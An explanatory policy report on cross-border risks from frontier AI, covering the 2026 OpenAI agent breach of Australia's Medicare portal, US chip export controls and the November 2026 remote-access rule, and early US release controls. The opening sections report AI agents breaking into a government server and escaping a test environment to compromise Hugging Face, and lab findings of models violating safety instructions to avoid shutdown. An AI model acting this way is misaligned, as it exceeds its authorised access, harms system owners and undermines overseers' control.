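# International coordination on cross-border risks from frontier AI

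## Why frontier AI risks cross borders and who could limit them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most in the United States and some in China, can train such models, while people in almost every country use them. Cross-border risk is possible harm to people outside the country where a developer builds or runs a model. Governments and companies have tried to limit this risk with trade controls, regional and national laws, voluntary pledges, shared testing, talks between rivals and treaties, some of which are still proposals.

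A fairly mild example of such harm comes from Australia. In June 2026 OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. (An AI agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal using software tools, with little or no human oversight.) Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal healthcare scheme, by making the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had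 reached patient records or personal information.

Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that the breach happened during training and involved an internal-only model without the safeguards the company applies to its public ones. A law that applied only once a company released a model would have come too late.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after looking back over billions of training and evaluation runs, but the company did not notify Australia's government until 10 September, 83 days after the event. It emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI had sent it. Most of the delay was therefore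 OpenAI's. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious hacking and had nothing suited to a case like this one. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the breach a new kind of cyber incident and an "emerging global challenge".

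### How the risk crosses borders

The most common route is remote access. A model runs in a data centre in one country, and users anywhere can reach it over the internet, just as the agent reached Canberra's servers. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, refuse customers or switch it off. A table in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a 40-member panel, rates these developers' ability to limit misuse as the highest for any release method, "but currently insufficient". The countries where people use these models have fewer options, because they depend on systems that, in the panel's view, most of them cannot build, inspect or audit.

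A developer loses control of a model once anyone can download and run its weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot monitor its use or step in when someone misuses it, and users can remove its safeguards by training it a little further. This independence from the developer also attracts many governments, because they can keep sensitive data at home and no foreign supplier can cut off their access. An agreement to restrict open weights would therefore deprive the countries it aimed to protect of these benefits.

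Theft can also spread a model across borders, without the developer's consent. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the cost of training it, and the developer cannot monitor how the copy is used. Security at a laboratory in California or Hangzhou therefore concerns governments elsewhere, which have no authority over it.

Deliberate misuse is another risk, and so far it shows most clearly in cyberattacks. Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, described AI as an "unprecedented" threat in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reported that the agency had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80% more than the year before, and that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies. The count doesn't show how much of the rise AI caused. The agency argues that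 AI lets attackers find weaknesses faster and strike at greater scale. A poorer country with few defenders would feel this most. The United Nations panel also notes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so safeguards that work in the developer's country may work less well abroad.

In loss of control, unlike misuse, nobody intends the harm. The Medicare breach is one example, and an incident that OpenAI reported on 21 July 2026 is another. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a briefing by the law firm Sparke Helmore, describes how an OpenAI agent broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The panel reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut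 down, and that leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Using forbidden means to do an assigned job is different from resisting operators, and the evidence of resistance comes mostly from experiments. The incidents outside the laboratory do show that a developer can lose track for weeks of what its agent is doing in another country.

Competitive pressure can cross borders even when no model or attacker does. A company that spends six months on extra tests may lose customers to one that does not, and a government that requires those tests may worry about falling behind a rival state. PM&C's review mentions market incentives to develop more capable systems quickly, and concludes that regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety. Some leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed their internal risk thresholds, which are levels of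 measured ability, or of processing power used to train or run AI, at which extra duties begin. But the United Nations panel notes that developers define these thresholds themselves, with no outside verification. Competitors therefore have to rely on a company's promise to keep to them.

### Who builds frontier AI, and how fast others follow

Few countries can currently train a frontier model, so limiting the risk would require the consent of only a few. The United Nations panel puts 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. Model output is less lopsided, with US institutions producing 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13, by the panel's count.

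The compute shares are probably somewhat out of date, but they are still a rough guide to who has the hardware. They resemble those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems up to March 2025 and also puts the United States' share at about 75%. According to that study, the performance of AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months. At that pace, it would have grown about fivefold between March 2025 and December 2026, so much of the hardware now in use may be newer than the figures.

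Private investment is even more concentrated. In 2025, it totaled $285.9 billion in US AI and $12.4 billion in Chinese AI, according to The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. Private figures understate China's total, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), because state-backed guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that would be around $8 billion a year, which would close only a small part of the gap.

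The money buys a fairly short lead. The Next Web put the US advantage in model performance at under three percentage points. Two estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up measure different things. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a study by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind the US frontier and found them drastically cheaper to use. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of the research group Epoch AI, found a longer lag in cyber abilities. The open-weight model with the best score on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. On either estimate, a government that persuades a US company to keep a dangerous ability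 off the market gains roughly half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability, unless Chinese developers hold back as well.

The cost of reaching a given level of ability is also falling, partly because of better hardware. In the supercomputer study, performance doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5 times a year, while the cost of the hardware doubles every year, so each unit of performance costs roughly a fifth less each year. Better training methods lower the cost further by reaching the same ability with less computation. As a result, a rule with a fixed compute threshold can stop covering some models with dangerous abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a law covers models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit for counting computation), and that the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. If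 that ability takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP today, it will take 10^25 FLOP in three years, and developers could then train a model with it that the law doesn't cover.

Few actors could limit frontier AI now, but the number will probably grow. The US and Chinese governments have the most direct power, because the developers are subject to their laws. A few other places matter because of the chip supply chain. The panel found that a single firm holds 80% or more of the world market at some steps: ASML of the Netherlands in the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC of Taiwan in making leading-edge chips, and the US company Nvidia in designing AI chips. Governments with large markets can attach conditions to doing business there. Companies also have considerable power, since the private sector produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and firms decide on safeguards and release. The panel found that most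 countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise even to assess a frontier model.

### A two-country example

An agreement is easier to negotiate among a few actors, but each may still have reason to proceed. In a simple example with invented numbers, two identical countries, A and B, each choose whether to proceed with a risky kind of AI development or hold back. A country that proceeds alone gains 10 and causes worldwide harm of 30. If both proceed, they compete for the same advantage, so each gains only 5, and total harm rises to 40. A country that holds back gains nothing and causes no harm.

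Each country's result depends on how much of the harm it bears. If A proceeds alone and bears 20% of the harm, it is left with 10 − 6 = 4, while B, which held back, loses 6. The table lists A's result first and B's second.

| Choice | Each bears 20% of the harm | Each bears 40% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A proceeds, B holds back | 4, −6 | −2, −12 |
| Both proceed | −3, −3 | −11, −11 |

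In the 20% column, if B holds back, A gets 4 by proceeding and 0 by holding back. If B proceeds, A gets −3 by proceeding and −6 by holding back. Proceeding is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both proceed and each gets −3, although each would get 0 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The remaining 60% of the harm, 24 units, falls on countries that had no part in the choice.

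With 40% of the harm on each country, A does better by holding back if B holds back (0 against −2), and slightly better by proceeding if B proceeds (−11 against −12). Mutual restraint is now stable, since neither country gains by abandoning it alone, but mutual recklessness is stable for the same reason. Which one results depends on how much the countries trust each other to hold back, and A does not need very much trust here. If p is the chance that B will hold back, A's expected payoff is −12(1 − p) from holding back and −2p − 11(1 − p) from proceeding, so holding back is better for A once p exceeds one third.

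A change in what governments believe about the harm can have the same effect as a change in each country's share of it. If each share stays at 20% but both governments come to think the harm would be twice as large, 60 and 80 instead of 30 and 40, the payoffs are the same as in the 40% column. If both think it would be three times as large as they first expected, each does better by holding back whatever the other does, so they need no agreement. But if only A believes the harm would be doubled, B proceeds anyway, and A then does slightly better by proceeding too. Shared evidence about risk, which the United Nations panel exists to supply, could therefore matter even though it obliges nobody to act.

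The two situations call for different agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone is weak because each side gains 4 by breaking it while the other keeps it. An agreement needs verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping it, and a penalty of more than 4. Repetition can sometimes supply the penalty. Suppose the countries face the same choice every year, and each responds to a breach by proceeding in every year that follows. A country that cheats then gains 4 once and loses 3 in every later year, so restraint is the better choice for a government that values next year's results at more than 4/7 of this year's. This works only if each side notices a breach in time and the first breach does not do irreparable damage. Where the problem is trust, verification still helps, mainly as reassurance, but regular contact or a credible public commitment may be enough.

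Real governments are less alike than A and B, disagree about the size of the harm, and do not fully control the companies that would cause it. The example helps identify what an agreement has to accomplish, but it is not evidence about what the United States or China will do.

### The instruments, and four questions about them

A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law, but it binds companies only through those states' laws. A political declaration is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty, so it is quicker to agree and easier to ignore. In the example, a declaration might persuade two nervous but willing countries to show restraint, but it would do very little in a prisoner's dilemma.

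A technical standard is an agreed specification of how to test, document or manage a system. Following one is usually voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign users. A country can adopt one without other countries' consent, and it may have extraterritorial reach, meaning that it affects people and companies outside that country.

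Other instruments are mainly for sharing information. A testing network links AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, so they can share methods and sometimes results. An incident channel is an agreed line of communication, with named contacts at each end, that governments or companies use to warn one another of an accident or attack. OpenAI and Australia had no working channel of this kind in September 2026, when a message about a foreign AI agent inside a government server sat for a day and a half in an inbox meant for the public.

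Four questions help compare these instruments: whom each one binds, what it restricts, how anyone checks compliance, and what happens when someone violates it. The answers often differ from what an instrument's title or signing ceremony suggests. An instrument may bind governments but not developers, or bind developers in only one country. It may restrict chips, training, release or particular uses, and a rule about release would not have covered the Medicare agent. Checks may rely on inspectors, outside testers or the developer's own account, and Australia learned of the June breach from OpenAI. The Australian government has since announced a regulator with power to impose penalties on all frontier companies that want to operate in the country. Five months after the breach, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was still not clear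 whether any Australian law had been broken.

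## United States export controls on AI chips

The United States can do more than any other country to slow a rival's frontier AI, because most of the chips that train leading models depend on American designs, software or factory equipment. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to send the most powerful of those chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces the rules.

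The stated purpose of the controls is military. The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cited China's efforts to modernise its armed forces with help from civilian industry. A year later, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. Neither rule requires American developers to make their own models safer, and neither would have stopped the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The controls affect cross-border risk indirectly, by changing how many actors can train a dangerous model and how long they take to catch up.

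### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The chip rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Whether an item needs a licence depends on its entry in a control list, its destination, its buyer and its intended use. AI chips come under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS treats Macau the same way. BIS normally applies a presumption of denial to these destinations, so it refuses a licence unless the applicant can give a strong reason for an exception.

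Most of the chips do not pass through the United States. Nvidia designs them in California and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to such chips. It applies if the chip, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of specified US technology or software. The chip must also exceed the performance limits and be destined for a covered country or company.

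If a Chinese company designs its own AI chip and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs a licence from the US government before it can deliver. This applies even when no American company is a party to the sale, because TSMC's production lines use American machines. The United States can enforce this rule abroad because a chipmaker that lost access to US equipment, parts and software could not keep making leading-edge chips.

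The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that, since 17 November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence wherever it is located, so a Chinese buyer cannot avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary elsewhere.

Compliance depends heavily on sellers, who have to screen their customers. Under the EAR, a company has "knowledge" of a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of it, so it gains nothing by not asking. Each criminal violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. One company complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and that others would refuse lawful sales to be safe. In its 2023 reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security rejected the complaint, but it simplified the calculations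 and listed five new warning signs for sellers.

### The performance test

The control list classifies chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can carry out each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Multiplying by bit length puts operations of different lengths on one scale, since a chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

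Tom's Hardware lists the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368. Multiplying the 8-bit figure, 296 trillion, by 8 gives the same result. The more powerful H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second (EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB* lists 989 trillion), so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840.

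The best-known limit is a total processing performance score of 4,800. Designers make chips that score just below it. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* describes one such chip, made for gaming. The H20 scores about half the limit, and the H200 scores more than three times the limit.

The full test is stricter because it also includes performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This prevents a company from escaping the control by replacing one large chip with several small ones. A data-centre chip is controlled if it has a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's silicon measures 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9. It narrowly avoids control under both rules because its TPP is just below 2,400 and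 its density is just below 3.2.

The lower limits probably explain two figures that seem to contradict the calculation above. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes H200 sales, puts the H200 almost ten times over the threshold, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts it nine times over. Both figures fit a threshold of 1,600, since 15,840 ÷ 1,600 = 9.9.

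TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance, which matters most in training. When a model answers a user, it rereads its weights from memory for each word or part of a word, so memory speed often limits how fast it can respond. The H20's memory is 19% faster than that of the H100, a chip that fails the test, at 4.0 terabytes a second against 3.35. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* found a similar advantage of 20% in running models. A chip that passes the test can therefore outperform one that fails it at running models, which now takes up much of the industry's capacity.

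| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 4.8 |
| Huawei 910C | 12,032 | 3.2 |

The figures for Huawei's chip come from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, a news explainer.

### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule combined the performance limit with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing power of its best chips but had slower connections. The October 2023 rule replaced the connection speed limit with a limit on performance density, which covered both chips, and Nvidia then designed the H20. The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to countries in the Middle East, Central Asia and elsewhere, with a presumption of approval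 for most buyers there.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor, and of more kinds of chipmaking equipment. The next month it addressed the risk that a front company might order chips for a Chinese company. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chipmakers and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise.

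The Biden administration published its broadest rule on chip exports a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, and to export the weights of some closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* outlines the rule's exceptions, including one for 18 allies and partners. Most other countries would have had a quota of computing power, while China would still have faced a presumption of denial. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

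In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which halted shipments. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the far stronger H200, with a 25% surcharge for the US government. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put potential demand at $40–50 billion and suggested Nvidia might be able to pass the surcharge on to its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into law on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth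 below 6.5 terabytes a second.

To sell to China, the exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment, so chips made in Taiwan must be sent there before they can go to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The American count includes past sales, so the cap is higher for a chip that has already sold well there. The Chinese customer must screen its users and block prohibited ones, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. BIS expected about 100 extra licence applications a year.

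None of the conditions concerns the safety of the models a buyer trains. The rule does not require a Chinese laboratory with a licensed H200 to test for dangerous abilities or report an accident.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips that they could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export because it transferred no hardware or software. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully buy H200s and rent them to a company in Beijing.

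The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to close this gap on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order requires. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

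The central provision is an end-use control, which depends on how a chip will be used. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The requirement applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. BIS will consider applications case by case.

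"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. The regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, add up the TPP of every chip, so the limit is about 758 H200s at 15,840 TPP each. At a typical 40% of their theoretical speed, 758 H200s would take about 385 days to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of the leading models of 2023. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve that time. A customer below the limit could still adapt existing models, run experiments and serve a fair number of users, but it would struggle to train a frontier model from scratch.

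Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains three features that make the control harder to avoid:

- Linked data centres count as one. If an operator connects several sites to share work as a single system, it has to add up the computing power it provides across all of them.
- The control follows the chip. If a data centre buys chips for a local bank and later switches them to a Chinese AI company, that change needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale.
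- A small share of American content is enough. The EAR usually exempt foreign products that contain only a little controlled US content, but companies can't use that exemption here.

A company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers. That would not give it a cluster large enough for one big training run, but it would help with experiments and serving users. The rule depends on each provider finding out who ultimately owns its customers, and no provider would see the other nine contracts. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for online shops and social media companies. These systems use the same hardware, so a provider would have to look at what its customer is running to tell whether the exemption applies.

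A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. Customers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports on the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly. So an American cloud company can build in Johor or São Paulo with less paperwork than a local competitor. The exemption covers only this provision, so the American company still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese one.

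The rule also gives chipmakers fewer ways to show that an order from a designer in a restricted country is harmless. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide. Most of the changes took effect immediately, but some deadlines fall later.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The data-centre control for new shipments and changes of use, licences for the five countries, the stricter chipmaking rules and the repeal |
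| About 19 December 2026 | End of a 30-day allowance for qualifying shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | End of public comments, after which BIS may revise the rule |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit to get a licence |

A data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge, which is unsurprising given the opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and says it may respond with measures such as import restrictions and stricter export rules.

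### Why the controls need partners

China could make up for lost imports by producing its own chips, so the United States also restricts exports of the machines that make them. It cannot do this well alone, because ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, come from the Netherlands, and Japanese companies lead in equipment for several other steps. If only American suppliers stopped selling to China, foreign ones could take over part of their business.

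The existing forum for coordinating export controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996 that maintains a common list of sensitive goods. Each member applies the list through its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Any change to the list needs the consensus of all members, including Russia. A proposal aimed at China, Russia's main strategic partner, had little chance, particularly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

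The United States therefore negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, the two governments whose cooperation it needed most. The three reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment on 23 July that year, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines on 1 September. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns, out of China. Neither country's measure names China, and each government decides for itself which licences to grant.

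The United States later gave other countries an incentive to match its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, issued in September 2024, adopted controls on semiconductor, quantum and additive manufacturing items that matched those of US partners, and created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. A government that copied the American list could expect easier trade with other members of the group, and Russia had no veto over the arrangement.

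Relations with the countries that buy chips have been less cooperative. According to Morrison Foerster, allies and industry protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before the Trump administration dropped it. The November rule puts new, unrequested burdens on five governments and threatens penalties if they ignore violations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore was reviewing the rule the day after BIS released it. Singapore's cooperation matters because inspectors in Singapore or Malaysia can visit a local data centre far more easily than BIS can.

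### What the controls have changed

The clearest sign that the controls have had an effect is China's 15% share of known AI supercomputing power, which is a fifth of the American share, according to the United Nations panel. The controls explain only part of that difference, because the United States also had more money and a head start. The panel's figures cover only known systems, so they may miss smuggled chips, which their owners have good reason to hide.

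The figures are also limited because they count machines by location rather than by user. A cluster in Malaysia used by a company in Beijing counts towards the 10% held by the rest of the world. If, hypothetically, Chinese companies rented a fifth of that 10%, the share they could use would be 17%.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, suggests how large the leaks could be. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between the company and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to a headline in The Information, these ties led to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. According to Stan, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week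 before the November rule after admitting an affair with Alice Huang.

These are press reports and official suspicions, and they do not establish how many chips reached China. But at an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. That is about 400 times the number of H200s that the new rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. If Chinese developers could use even a tenth of them, a single intermediary would have supplied enough for a very large training cluster.

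Chinese chips have improved under the controls. By the explainer's figures, Huawei's 910C has 76% of the H200's processing performance and two thirds of its memory speed. Huawei's earlier 910B has a TPP of 5,120, more than twice the H20's, which suggests that China does not depend entirely on cut-down American chips. Both Huawei chips exceed the 4,800 TPP limit on American chip sales to China.

Production volume constrains Huawei more than the design of any one chip. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. The United States restricted exports of this memory in December 2024, and the controls seem to have had a direct effect. However, the analysis dates from September 2025, and Chinese memory makers have had more than a year since then to catch up.

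American and Chinese models differ much less in performance than the two countries do in hardware. Chinese open-weight models trail the American frontier by roughly four to seven months, depending on the measure. This is weak evidence that the controls failed, since nobody knows how long the lag would have been without them. Chinese developers can make up for scarce chips with better training methods, or by learning from published work and the outputs of American models. A chip shortage probably has more effect on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve, which comparisons of the best models do not measure.

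### Time, leverage and substitution

Supporters argue that the controls buy time. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would help protect America's lead. The extra time can improve safety if someone uses it for that purpose. An American developer with a one-year lead could spend three months on extra tests and still be ahead, but the same tests would use up most of a four-month lead. The controls do not require developers to use the time for testing, and a developer may instead use it to build the next model sooner.

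The usual objection to a ban is that buyers will turn to foreign competitors. After the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern about controls that only one country applies, and that it kept them as narrow as it could. The regulations also provide for case-by-case review of some applications if a foreign product outside the controls does the same job.

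Events have partly confirmed the warning. Huawei has a large protected market that it might otherwise have shared with Nvidia, and Chinese regulators have steered buyers towards domestic chips even when American ones were available. But the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry well before October 2022, and would probably have paid for one without the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should remain. If production limits the supply of Chinese chips, each H200 sold to China adds to the country's computing power and does little to slow Huawei, which can sell everything it makes anyway. The case for selling would be stronger if Chinese factories were making more chips than they could sell.

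Frequent changes weaken the controls whichever side is right. BIS defended the sudden start of the 2022 rule by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Chinese companies likewise had good reason to buy H20s and rent H200s while both were legal, because they knew the rules might tighten. The United States has also banned the H20, allowed it again and then licensed a chip six times as powerful, which gives Chinese planners little reason to rely on American supply.

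The other argument for controls is that they give a government leverage, because it can trade access to the chips it withholds. The Trump administration has used chips this way. According to the Institute for Progress, it withheld the B30A, a newer Nvidia chip, during trade talks with China. It also approved exports of the H200 in return for a share of the revenue. Selling access for money leaves the government less to offer in exchange for other things, such as a promise to test models before release or to report serious accidents.

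Critics worry that the controls make such a promise harder to get. A government that believes a rival is trying to slow its whole economy may see a proposal for joint safety rules as another attempt to do so. In the two-country example, it would think the other side very unlikely to hold back, and would then proceed even if it feared the technology. The record so far is less bleak, as the American and Chinese leaders still met in Shenzhen days after the November rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) also accepts the controls as an important tool of national security, even though its members lose sales because of them.

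The controls may also help countries verify a future agreement. A limit on frontier training would be easier to check if few companies could make the necessary chips and sellers already kept records of who had them. This would work only while China needed foreign chips. Once its own factories could supply a frontier developer, American sales records would cover only part of China's computing power, and the United States would need China's help to track the rest.

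## Government control of model releases in the United States and China

Chip controls limit what a rival can train. In 2026 the United States and China also began to control what their own companies may do with models after training them. President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary testing scheme, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two American models off the market. China has drafted rules on sending AI technology abroad. Nearly every frontier developer is subject to one of these two governments, and each government can act without anyone else's consent.

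### Executive Order 14409

The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is mostly about cybersecurity. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it directs agencies to protect their own systems and to set up a clearinghouse for government and industry to coordinate the search for software flaws. Section 3 covers AI models that could find such flaws. It requires officials to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

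This threshold is based on ability instead of compute, so a dangerous model can't avoid it just because training now takes less compute. But it covers only cyber ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside it. The benchmark is also secret, so another government can't apply the same threshold.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. If the model does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners", who get the model next. The aim is to give defenders a head start. If a model can find holes in hospital software, for example, the software's supplier can use it to patch them before criminals have the same tool. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR,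 reports that a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

Section 3 expressly does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls.

Officials had 60 days to design the framework. They reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

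### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's two most advanced models in June were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence for any export of either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may not cover.

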